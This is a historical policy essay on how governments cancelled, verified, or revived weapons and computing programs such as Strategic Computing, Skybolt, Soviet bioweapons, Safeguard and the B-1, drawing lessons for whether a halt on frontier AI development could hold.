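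Japan had announced an ambitious computing program in 1982, which helped DARPA sell its own. Congress wanted definite objectives and milestones. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the technology broadly and see what uses emerged. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted specific military applications to drive the research and appeal to Congress. The published plan followed Cooper's approach and promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system.

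All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. Strategic Computing promised systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. These figures come from Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), which Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* reviews and quotes at length. Roland and Shiman asked people at DARPA to name a program document they could accept at face value, and nobody could think of one.

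The program produced most of the hardware it had planned, but not the machine intelligence. Expert systems became unmanageable as they grew, and a system built for one task was little use for another. The self-driving vehicle confused shadows and patches of asphalt with the edge of the road. When engineers mounted its camera on a turning base, the vehicle swerved from side to side until it left the road. The milestones that had helped to win the program's funding also began to shape the research, as Martin Marietta, the contractor, increasingly worked toward the next scheduled demonstration at the expense of more general abilities.

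Saul Amarel took over the computing office in 1985. He had not designed the program, and he thought the goal of general machine intelligence had been too ambitious from the start. He redirected the work toward specific military uses. Congress also cut the Pentagon's research spending at the end of that year, which cost DARPA $47.5 million, and a new law to balance the federal budget brought further cuts.

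By 1987 another manager, Jacob Schwartz, was preparing to end contracts with two companies that were building general-purpose expert systems. DARPA drafted but never released a plan for a second phase, which moved machine intelligence from the top of the program's pyramid and classed it as a kind of software. After 1988 the agency stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in its annual reports and testimony to Congress. The original AI goals had disappeared by 1990.

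DARPA lost little. It kept the parts that worked, especially computers with many processors running in parallel, and continued the work under the name "high performance computing". Roland and Shiman found that the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same. An agency that cares most about its budget and staff would likewise drop a goal that had become an embarrassment and carry on with most of the work. Strategic Computing also produced some useful systems. One of them, DART, helped plan logistics for the 1991 Gulf War and reportedly saved the Pentagon more than the whole program had cost.

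Gwern thinks the managers had little to do with the outcome, because computers of the time were far too slow and nobody had methods that could have used faster ones. Roland and Shiman gave more weight to changes of leadership and political interference, but in the end they too described a story "driven by the technology". Technology does seem to explain why the program failed, but the managers still affected how quickly DARPA admitted the failure. Kahn and Cooper had built their plans around general machine intelligence, which Amarel gave up on in his first years.

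The case is only limited evidence that a government could halt AI today. DARPA gave up the goal of machine intelligence after spending seven years and a great deal of money on it, without any public campaign against it. But the technology did not work and had few users, and DARPA had other research ready to fund instead.

### How agencies end programs, and the case of Skybolt

An agency with a limited budget has to choose among its programs, and it may cancel one to protect its mission. In 2004 the US Army's leaders proposed cancelling the Comanche helicopter and spending the more than $14 billion planned for it on other Army aircraft, so the money would stay in army aviation. Trades like this help to explain why the military services initiated about a third of the cancellations that McNicol and colleagues counted.

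Military services also compete with one another. In the late 1950s the Air Force worried that Soviet defenses would make its bombers useless. Skybolt, a nuclear missile with a range of about 1,000 miles, would let a B-52 fire from a safe distance and so keep bombers useful for many more years. But the Air Force was also building Minuteman, a missile launched from silos in the United States, and the Navy was putting Polaris missiles in submarines.

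Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961 after running the Ford Motor Company, compared weapons by what they did, regardless of which service owned them. Late in 1962 he decided to cancel the Skybolt missile. It was complicated and increasingly expensive, and none of its first five test launches had fully succeeded. President Kennedy said it would cost $2.5 billion when the country already had billions invested in Polaris and Minuteman. The money already spent on those two missiles was an argument for stopping Skybolt, because it had paid for alternatives that worked.

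McNamara had no history with Skybolt before 1961, but Kennedy had asked Congress for extra money for it in the same message that ended the nuclear-powered aircraft. By 1962, the administration was therefore reversing its own policy. Having substitutes for the missile probably mattered more than having a secretary who was new to the project. Air Force leaders wanted to keep Skybolt, but they could hardly claim that the country would be defenseless without it.

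Britain's opposition was harder to overcome. It had cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and was relying on Skybolt to keep its bombers useful. When Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962, Kennedy offered to split the remaining development costs, but Macmillan wanted Polaris instead, and Kennedy agreed to provide it. Skybolt made its first successful test flight the day after the talks ended, but the program remained cancelled.

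To end Skybolt, the United States had to supply Britain with a different missile. The British government accepted the replacement because it kept its nuclear force, even though the job of carrying it later passed from the Royal Air Force to the navy. McNamara could overrule one service because the other weapons preserved what the president and the prime minister cared about. It would have been much harder to get both countries to give up long-range nuclear missiles altogether.

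## Rival states: when fear of falling behind prevents a halt

The United States and Britain wanted long-range nuclear missiles largely because the Soviet Union had them. Fear of a rival can keep a program going even if no contractor, agency or embarrassed official is protecting it. The same fear, usually of China, is a common argument against halting AI.

A state that is building a weapon mainly because a rival is building one should be willing to stop once it can see that the rival has stopped. If the program continues for domestic reasons, such as jobs, agencies or past spending, the rival's decision should make little difference. If a state stops while its rival continues, fear of falling behind can't have been as strong as people thought.

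Foreign rivalry and domestic interests are hard to separate in practice as explanations for why a program continues, because people with a domestic interest in it often exaggerate the foreign threat. Fear of foreign rivals helped prolong the American nuclear-powered aircraft and supersonic transport programs.

### A race that neither side wants

Suppose states A and B are each developing the same weapon and must decide whether to halt or continue. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

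| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer a joint halt (3 each) to a race (1 each). But if A expects B to continue, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting, so it continues. If A expects B to halt, it still does better by continuing, because being the only one with the weapon is worth 4. B reasons the same way, so they race even though both would prefer a joint halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

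Verification lowers the expected payoff from cheating because the other state may discover it. Let p be the chance that a state discovers the other's cheating in time to restart its own program. Both states then race, which is worth 1 to each. If B halts, A can expect 4 − 3p from cheating and 3 from halting honestly, so halting is better for A if p is greater than one third.

That isn't quite enough for a halt, because A still does better by continuing if it is sure that B will cheat. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will keep the agreement. Halting is worth 3q + p(1 − q) to A, and continuing is worth (4 − 3p)q + (1 − q). Halting is therefore better if

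q > (1 − p) / 2p

If the chance of discovering cheating is 40%, A must be at least 75% sure of B before it halts. That threshold falls to 50% when the chance of discovery is 50%, and to 12.5% when it is 80%. Good verification can therefore make up for a great deal of distrust, but inspectors have to discover cheating early enough. If a few months' lead were decisive, it would not help to catch every cheat a year later.

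A could also decide that the weapon isn't worth having. Suppose that building it would lower A's payoff by 1 and bring no benefit, and that B's having it would lower A's payoff by 1 whatever A did. The next table compares A's payoffs in all three situations.

| A's choice | B's choice | No verification | 80% chance of discovery | A does not want the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Halt | 3 | 3 | 3 |
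| Continue | Halt | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Halt | Continue | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Continue | Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, A does better by halting whether or not B does, so it needs neither a treaty nor inspectors. B may judge the situation differently and continue development.

The model assumes that each state acts as a single decision maker, and the history of weapons programs gives good reason to doubt this. The model is still useful for working out what a government must have believed when it stopped or continued.

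### The American biological weapons program

President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program on November 25, 1969, more than two years before the United States signed a treaty banning such weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the program had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, so anyone judging by sunk costs or momentum would have expected it to continue.

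Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said that germ warfare could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics and harm to future generations. He also hoped to set an example. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that August, but when Nixon spoke, only Canada had supported it.

Nixon did not assume that the Soviet Union would also give up biological weapons. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he said that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to a surprise attack by an enemy who kept them. The National Security Council's classified *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) continued defensive research, including any study of offensive methods needed for defense, and directed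 the Central Intelligence Agency to keep monitoring other countries' programs. These precautions reduced the danger to the United States if the Soviets did not follow.

The same order treated chemical weapons differently. The United States would not use them first, but it would keep them to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Fear of the Soviet Union evidently still mattered to Nixon, since he kept chemical weapons in case the Soviets used theirs. He must have given up biological weapons largely because he thought they were of little value to a country that already had nuclear ones.

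Politics at home probably helped. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing pressure on Nixon over the use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam. Renouncing germ warfare was a concession to his critics, but his order exempted tear gas and herbicides. He gave up little if the weapons had little military value, so this explanation supports the other one.

The decision also followed a review lasting more than six months, the first of its kind in over 15 years. Officials had to ask what the weapons were for, a question that reviewers of the M10 Booker later wished the Army had asked sooner. Some of the specialists' work also survived, because the government kept the defensive research and turned former weapons buildings into cancer laboratories.

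### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Its leaders had secretly decided to expand their biological weapons program at some point in the previous three years, and they went ahead with the expansion after signing.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no system of inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1980 the parties agreed that the ban covered weapons made by genetic engineering, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. The Soviets had been working on such weapons since before 1975, under the codename Ferment.

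The Soviet bioweapons program became the largest in history. Kenneth Alibek, a former senior scientist in the program who moved to the United States, estimated that it employed about 70,000 people. They worked at five military sites and 47 others, many of them disguised as civilian institutes, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives several reasons for the program's expansion. One is that many Soviet officials did not believe Nixon had ended the American program. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. When a Soviet delegation toured the former American facilities in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

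The United States had made this suspicion worse in the late 1960s by running a covert campaign to make the Soviets think it had a secret biological weapons program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in a history that the Federation of American Scientists summarizes in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

But distrust is only part of the explanation. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program had ended. He also gives a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West, and he seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay for genetic engineering only if it could lead to weapons. He reportedly said that nobody would support an offer of ten new drugs,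 but one weapon would get full support.

Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program. Smirnov had to defend it against colleagues in the Defense Ministry, who argued that it had achieved little and that the country's growing nuclear forces made it unnecessary. Much the same argument seems to have prevailed in Washington. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened that argument in Moscow, so American restraint may have come closer to working than the outcome implies. But Smirnov and Ovchinnikov could answer with alarming reports about American research that few people had the information to dispute.

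In the payoff table, leaders who thought the Americans were still building the weapons would get 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping, while leaders who knew the Americans had stopped would get 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. Both would continue if nobody could catch them. A secret weapon is also a poor deterrent, because the enemy doesn't know about it. This suggests the planners cared at least as much about gaining an advantage in a war as about preventing one.

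Inspections would have made cheating riskier, but the 1972 visit shows their limits. The visitors could see that one set of buildings was no longer making weapons, but they couldn't rule out production elsewhere. Soviet officials later claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies. Verification is also less useful if the officials who interpret the results need a foreign threat to justify their own program.

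Much of this remains uncertain. The Soviet archives are closed, and the scientists who have talked about the program were not senior enough to know why the leadership approved it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish what the weapons were for, or whether the main target was the United States, Europe or China. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and ordered it ended, but the military laboratories have never opened to outsiders.

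### Safeguard and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In missile defense, the two rivals reached an agreement they could verify. In March 1969 Nixon decided to deploy Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors and large radars meant to protect American missile silos. The State Department's Office of the Historian describes it as a modified version of an earlier plan.

His advisers knew that the case for Safeguard was not straightforward. The National Security Council (1969) minutes of a meeting that month record David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, as seeing "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead". Safeguard survived in the Senate that August only because the vote was tied.

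Missile defenses can make an arms race worse. If one state can shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival can build more missiles to get through, and both may spend more without becoming safer. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site.

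*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) explains that each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to check on the other. This was practical because a nationwide defense needs enormous radars that take years to build, so the other side would probably discover cheating in time to respond. Such monitoring would have been almost useless for detecting a biological weapons program hidden in a pharmaceutical factory.

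The treaty allowed the United States to finish one Safeguard site, in North Dakota. The system cost between $5 billion and $6 billion. The Army declared the site fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. The site closed in early 1976, although the military kept one radar to watch for incoming missiles.

The treaty didn't require this closure, and the Soviet Union kept its own site around Moscow. The United States had already spent billions of dollars on Safeguard, but the system's value had fallen too far to justify the cost of running it. Its 100 interceptors could do little against Soviet missiles, which were beginning to carry several warheads each. The treaty had also left the program with fewer supporters, since it allowed only one site and Nixon's original plan had allowed for as many as 12.

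Safeguard's supporters also argued that the Soviets would agree to limits only if the Americans had something to give up. If the supporters were right, continuing the program helped bring about the treaty that later made it pointless. But the Soviets had their own reasons to fear an expensive race, so they might have agreed to the treaty without Safeguard.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and Moscow lasted 30 years. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defenses against missiles from countries the treaty didn't bind.

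### States that gave up nuclear weapons programs

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to build nuclear weapons once it was able to. Three years later President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the means by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for work on nuclear risks, writes in Asterisk that such forecasts failed because forecasters assumed the barriers were technical. Most governments that could have built the bomb decided it wasn't worth building.

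Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments undertook or considered. If today's nuclear powers account for nine of these, the other 22 to 29, about three quarters, did not leave a state with a lasting arsenal. That gives a rough idea of how often governments turned back, though not all of these programs ended by choice. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and United Nations inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's program after the 1991 Gulf War.

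It is much rarer for a state to give up nuclear weapons it already has. Only four have done so, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited theirs when the Soviet Union broke up and traded them for economic help and security assurances. South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself.

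**South Africa.** The apartheid government secretly built six nuclear weapons in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it was diplomatically isolated and fighting in Angola against forces backed by Cuba and the Soviet Union. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. He decided to dismantle the weapons, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk told parliament about the program in 1993, and international inspectors then checked its records and facilities.

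De Klerk said the threat had faded and the weapons had become an obstacle to better relations with the rest of the world. A less flattering explanation is that his government did not want a future black-majority government to inherit them. Either way, the weapons had lost their value to the people who controlled them. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbor, so the case is weak evidence of whether a state would disarm in the middle of a race. It does show that a government can give up a finished weapon, not just one that is behind schedule.

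Sweden is a better test of whether rivalry prevents a halt, because it stopped pursuing a bomb while the Soviet Union, across the Baltic, was building thousands of nuclear weapons. Sweden began its research in 1945, and in the 1950s its military chief publicly argued for a Swedish bomb. In 1963 McNamara listed Sweden among eight countries that might have one within ten years.

Sweden's ruling Social Democrats were divided over whether to build a nuclear bomb, and their women's organization campaigned against it. At the end of the 1950s the government put off the decision and paid for research it described as defensive. The delay gave opponents time and spared the government an open fight with the bomb's supporters. Military leaders also began to see that a nuclear program would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and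 wound down its weapons work.

Sweden was officially neutral, but its leaders had reason to think that the United States would not let the Soviet Union conquer it. That made it less dangerous for Sweden to stop its nuclear weapons program unilaterally. The United States explicitly promised to protect its formal allies, usually on condition that they gave up any plans for nuclear weapons of their own.

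Such a guarantee can give a state the same payoffs as if it did not want the weapon. In the example, an ally's protection might raise the value of halting alone from 0 to 2, and the threat of losing that protection might cut the value of continuing alone from 4 to 2. The state would then halt whatever its rival did, but only while it trusted its ally.

### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to restrain weapons from ancient times to the present, and they group the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. States want an agreement if the weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. An agreement is feasible if the rules are clear, states can follow them and check that others do, and few states have to agree.

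They consider military value the most important condition. States have been far more willing to give up chemical weapons than nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons cause more suffering, because chemical weapons are less decisive in war. Chemical weapons still have some use, since they at least force enemy troops to fight in gas masks, so a weapon doesn't have to be worthless before states will limit it.

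Complicated rules often fail, especially in wartime, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two parties and applied in peacetime, which helps explain why its complicated rules worked. Agreements with more members usually need a simpler rule. In a passage in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, Paul Scharre quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that "some gas" raises questions about where and how much, while "no gas" is simple. Scharre and Lamberth add that "no AI" would be much less clear, since people disagree about what counts as AI.

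Researchers disagree about several of the other conditions. Scharre and Lamberth compare two earlier studies, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Both scholars agree that effective weapons are the hardest to control. Watts thinks that public disapproval can make a weapon easier to regulate, while Crootof calls this factor "far from decisive". Crootof also expects an existing treaty to make later controls more likely to succeed. Scharre and Lamberth agree that one successful agreement can lead to another, but they find that making an agreement legally binding makes little difference.

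Scharre and Lamberth think fear that an enemy will respond in kind is what keeps states to their agreements. Robichaud puts more weight on norms, and thinks the shared belief that states shouldn't acquire nuclear weapons may have done more to limit their spread than sanctions or guarantees. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Scharre and Lamberth are thinking mainly of armies at war and Robichaud of governments in peacetime. Neither view fits Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons very well, because he made it before there was a treaty and without any promise that the Soviets would do the same.

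Whether the Biological Weapons Convention succeeded also depends on how success is defined. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the most successful agreements, while accepting that it has had violators. That is reasonable if success means that most countries have no such weapons. But the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program ever while it was a party, so the convention failed to stop a determined rival for about 20 years.

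Military value is a hard condition to test, because people can easily infer that a weapon had little value from the fact that a state gave it up. Value also depends on who is judging, since the American and Soviet governments judged biological weapons differently at almost the same time. The best evidence is what officials did or wrote before they knew the outcome, such as Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons for deterrence while giving up biological ones.

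### Stopping with and without wanting the weapon

A government that no longer wants a weapon can stop developing it without a partner or an inspector. If it later finds that its rival has cheated, it has little reason to start again. The United States took this view of biological weapons, and Congress took it of the Safeguard missile defense system in 1975. The hard part is persuading a government that the weapon is not worth having, and its rival may remain unpersuaded.

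A government that still wants a weapon will stop building it only in exchange for something, such as verifiable restraint by a rival or protection by an ally. It then has to keep checking that it is getting what it was promised. If a new threat appears or the ally becomes unreliable, it may resume building, as the United States did with missile defense after 2002.

The two kinds of restraint can look identical from outside for years. One difference is how a government would respond if it learned that its rival was cheating. A government that expects frontier AI to bring it wealth and military power would probably resume work at once, so a halt between such governments would depend on verification. Verification would be unnecessary only if one of them came to believe that the next models would harm it even if it built them first.

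## Whether a cancelled program stays cancelled

President Carter stopped production of the B-1 bomber in 1977, but by 1988 the US Air Force had a hundred of them. Supporters of a cancelled program still want the weapon, and they can try again under a different name or a different president.

After a government cancels a program, it can give up the capability as well (abandonment), get the capability from a different program (replacement), or restart the cancelled program, usually with changes (revival).

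Whether a capability counts as abandoned or replaced depends on how broadly one describes it. The United States abandoned the nuclear-powered bomber, but long-range missiles replaced it as a way to threaten Soviet targets with nuclear weapons. If capabilities are described broadly enough, governments have hardly ever abandoned one. The labels are more useful for a specific job, such as flying a crewed bomber through modern air defenses.

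In 1985 the Center for Defense Information, an independent group led by former military officers, counted at least 17 major weapons projects, each costing more than $100 million, that the Pentagon or Congress had cancelled since 1957. The Los Angeles Times' *Sgt. York Gun the Latest of a Number of Projects Killed* reported the count and described several projects that had later returned, but it did not say how many of the 17 had done so, so the count can't show how often cancellations last.

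One of the returning projects was a mobile Minuteman missile, which would move around to avoid attack. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1962 after spending $108.4 million. The idea came back in the 1970s as a plan for a mobile MX missile and again in the 1980s as the Midgetman, or Small ICBM, which the government cancelled as the Cold War ended. In over 30 years of trying, the United States never deployed a mobile land-based intercontinental missile.

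### Carter's decision

The B-1 was itself a replacement for the B-70, a bomber the Air Force had wanted that would have flown too high and fast for Soviet defenses. But in 1960 the Soviets shot down a high-flying American U-2 spy plane, and the government later cancelled the B-70 after spending nearly $1.5 billion on it. The Air Force turned to a bomber that could approach its targets at very low altitude, under Soviet radar. Rockwell became the main contractor, and the Air Force planned to buy 244 B-1s.

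By 1977 the government had spent $4.7 billion on the B-1. Congress had put off deciding whether to start production until after the 1976 election (Hodgson 2010, *Deciding to Buy*). That left the decision to Carter, who had called the plane wasteful during his campaign. His administration first slowed the program, with the new defense secretary, Harold Brown, cutting the next year's purchase from eight aircraft to five (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*).

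On June 30, 1977, Carter announced that the B-1 would not go into production. One of his main reasons was the price, which had risen from an original estimate of $30 million per aircraft to about $100 million, according to FAS. He also had an alternative, the air-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a nuclear warhead that a B-52 could release from a safe distance. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said that evening on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the B1 Bomber* that B-52s with cruise missiles would be as effective as the B-1 and cost about 20% less. Hodgson also reports that intelligence analysts expected the B-1 to get through Soviet defenses for only five to ten years longer than the B-52.

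The Air Force had wanted the Skybolt missile for much the same purpose as the cruise missile. The government gave up that capability in 1962, but it returned with the cruise missile and helped to end another program.

Sources disagree about whether a second alternative, secret research on stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar, influenced the decision. Hodgson counts it among the considerations against the B-1. But *A Tale of Two Bombers* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reports that Brown always maintained that the prospect of a stealth bomber played no part. Cruise missiles probably mattered more, because in 1977 the stealth research had not yet become a bomber program.

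### How the B-1's supporters responded

The B-1 bomber had well-organized supporters. Kotz's *The Chesapeake Bay goose hunt, the beautiful secretary* describes secret meetings at the Pentagon in 1975 where Air Force officers and Rockwell officials chose the best person to lobby each member of Congress. They assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, who later protected the Clinch River reactor, to a lobbyist for a company that hoped to build the bomber's wings in Nashville.

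After Carter cancelled the B-1, the Air Force's top general, David Jones, refused to campaign against the decision and said it belonged to the president. Gordon Adams, who described the iron triangle, argues in Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber* that the Air Force was unenthusiastic about the bomber because its budget was shrinking and it cared more about fighters. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Jones's 1976 testimony that the B-1 was the Air Force's top priority, or with the Joint Chiefs' advice to Carter to build it.

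But the Air Force still wanted a new bomber. By September 1977 it was asking to turn the smaller FB-111 into a long-range bomber, partly to salvage technology from the B-1. Carter wanted that work "kept at a minimum", according to the editors' notes to *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (Lance)*.

Congress at first declined to take back $462 million it had already approved for production, so in October the Pentagon had to plan for two more bombers. The Air Force never got them, but it did get money to complete a fourth prototype and continue flight tests, which ran until 1981 and totaled more than 2,000 hours. Responsible Statecraft puts the money for continued research at over $400 million.

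Carter supported the tests as insurance in case the alternatives ran into trouble. He also said he might change his mind if relations with the Soviet Union became drastically worse. When he cancelled production, he kept much of what a later president would need to restart it.

### Why the B-1 came back

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the following April an American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran failed. Some members of Congress asked Carter to reconsider the B-1, which he had said he might do. *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980), a Heritage Foundation account critical of his policy, reports that he did not.

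Rockwell had meanwhile adapted its plane to Carter's policy by proposing a simpler version that would carry only cruise missiles. In May 1980 the House voted 297 to 119 against cutting $200 million for it. Later that year Congress passed a law requiring a new bomber by 1987, as Bodilly (1993) recounts in *Case Study of Risk Management in the USAF B-1B Bomber Program*. The candidates were the B-1, a modified version of it, an enlarged FB-111 and a stealth bomber. Carter favored the stealth bomber, while Ronald Reagan campaigned on reviving the B-1.

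After Reagan's victory, his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still doubted that the B-1 was worth buying for the few years before a stealth bomber could replace it. Air Force analysts told him that 100 B-1s would cost $27 billion, more than Congress was likely to accept. The Air Force then pressed Rockwell to commit to $20.5 billion, and Weinberger changed his mind. In July 1981 Reagan decided to buy 100 B-1s, and that October he announced plans for 132 stealth bombers as well.

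Comparing 1977 with 1981 helps to show how much each influence contributed.

| Influence | 1977 | 1981 | What it best explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors and jobs | Strong | Strong | Why the B-1 remained a candidate |
| Prototypes and research | Available | Available, with more testing | Why the B-1 could be ready by 1987 |
| Fear of the Soviet Union | Lower | Higher | Why Congress demanded a new bomber |
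| Defense budget | Tight | Growing quickly | Why the Air Force could have two new bombers |
| The president | Opposed | Committed to the B-1 | Why the government chose the B-1 |

Contractors and prototypes can't explain the reversal by themselves, because the B-1 had both when Carter cancelled it. By the time it was revived, the threat, the budget and the president had all changed. Congress passed its bomber law while Carter was still in office, so he would probably have had to accept some new bomber even if he had been re-elected, though probably not the B-1.

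The military case for the B-1 had arguably weakened by 1981. Brown called the 1977 decision "a close call" but said that by 1981 it "wasn't close at all", because stealth looked so much better. Brown was defending his own record, and the stealth bomber was still only a design. But Weinberger shared some of Brown's doubts about the B-1, which suggests that Reagan's promise strongly influenced the decision to revive it.

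The prototypes and tests that Carter let continue also helped revive the B-1. No stealth bomber could have met the 1987 deadline, so without that work the obvious choice would have been the enlarged FB-111, which the head of the Strategic Air Command already preferred because it was cheaper and would be ready sooner. Contractors may also have helped to exclude the FB-111. Congress required the new bomber to carry cruise missiles, which the FB-111 could not do. Bodilly reports that Kotz attributes this requirement to legislators whose districts stood to gain from the B-1.

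Reagan's decision revived the B-1 and started its replacement, the stealth bomber that became the B-2. The new B-1B was harder to detect than the original, and the Air Force began sending it to bases in 1985.

### The Cheyenne helicopter

In the 1960s the US Army developed the AH-56 Cheyenne, an attack helicopter that could escort transport helicopters or support ground troops. Its designers hoped for speeds of up to 275 miles per hour. But the technology was not ready, and one prototype crashed, killing its pilot. According to Task & Purpose, the Air Force also feared that the Army was taking over one of its jobs, and the Vietnam War left less money for new weapons.

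The Army cancelled the Cheyenne in 1972 but still wanted an attack helicopter, and it soon began work on what became the AH-64 Apache. The Apache, which was slower, safer and more conventional, entered service in the mid-1980s. Opponents had stopped one design and delayed the capability by more than a decade, but the Army still got its attack helicopter. The Cheyenne's failures may even have helped the Army decide which ambitions to drop.

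### Project Pluto

The United States abandoned the nuclear ramjet missile. Between 1957 and 1964, Project Pluto developed a reactor to power a cruise missile that would fly low at about three times the speed of sound. The reactor would heat incoming air, which would shoot out of the back and push the missile forward, so it could fly for a very long time without ordinary fuel. It would also have spread radioactive material along its route.

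Engineers tested two reactors on the ground in Nevada, and both worked, but the Pentagon cancelled the project in July 1964. By then it had ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour and were very hard to stop, and nobody had found a good place to test a flying reactor.

The United States has not returned to the idea of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but Russia announced one in 2018, which shows that even when one country abandons a program for good, other countries can still pursue it.

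### What makes a halt last

The biggest difference between Pluto and the Cheyenne was that the Pentagon already had something better than Pluto. Better substitutes had also helped to end the nuclear-powered aircraft. But a substitute has to satisfy the people who wanted the original weapon. Carter thought cruise missiles were good enough, while Air Force leaders saw them as an addition to a bomber that could enter Soviet airspace. They could still tell the next president that they needed that bomber.

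Surviving research makes a cancelled program easier to revive but doesn't by itself cause a revival. Some of the research behind the nuclear-powered aircraft continued after Kennedy ended the program, but no later president restarted it. The B-1 bomber, which was revived, had both surviving research and a military service that still wanted it.

A change of government can likewise revive a program only if someone still wants it. Several presidents after Kennedy could have restarted the nuclear-powered aircraft or Project Pluto, but they had no reason to. The B-1 was different because Carter had cancelled it so publicly that his opponents could use the cancellation as a symbol of weakness. A halt is more likely to be reversed after the next election if only one party supports it than if both do.

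Dispersing a team also does less to prevent a program's revival than one might expect. The Los Angeles Times' *A Send-Off for Last B-1 Bomber* reports that Rockwell needed 27,000 workers for the revived bomber and had to build most of that workforce in a few years. With enough money, Rockwell did so. The design, prototypes and test results had survived, and these would have been harder to replace than most of the workers.

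These conclusions come from a handful of well-known programs. Cancellations that nobody tried to reverse get less attention, so famous revivals like the B-1 probably make cancellation look less permanent than it usually is.

### Keeping or dispersing the team during a pause

The failed attempt to take back the B-1's production money provides a rare record of how much even a short stop can disrupt a program. In October 1977, about three months after Carter's announcement, officials told GAO (1977) that more than 8,000 people had lost their jobs. They expected Rockwell to need about 60 days to restart production work and the next two bombers to arrive roughly six to nine months late, a delay two or three times as long as the stop.

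The Pentagon estimated that it would lose about $100 million by stopping and restarting. Around $25 million of this was for laying people off and rehiring them, and the rest was for ending contracts. Rockwell estimated that building three bombers would cost $130 million to $180 million more than the original estimate of $650 million to $700 million. Rockwell was negotiating a new contract at the time, so it had a reason to quote a high figure.

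The longer halt seems to have delayed the B-1 by little more than the length of the halt itself. The Air Force had expected its first operational B-1 by 1981 and got it in 1985, after a halt of about four years. But it kept the delay that short by starting production before testing was finished. The plane's electronics, which engineers had not fully developed before the cancellation, did not work properly for years. Bodilly blames the fixed budget and deadline, which meant managers could deal with technical problems only by accepting a less capable aircraft.

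Keeping teams and facilities together therefore makes a pause easier to end early, because work can resume sooner, but breaking them up gives the workers, owners and officials who would lose out more reason to resist the pause. Even a pause that keeps the teams may not win opponents over. John Rousselot, a Republican congressman from California, said on the day of Carter's announcement that continued testing was a comfort only if it eventually led to production.

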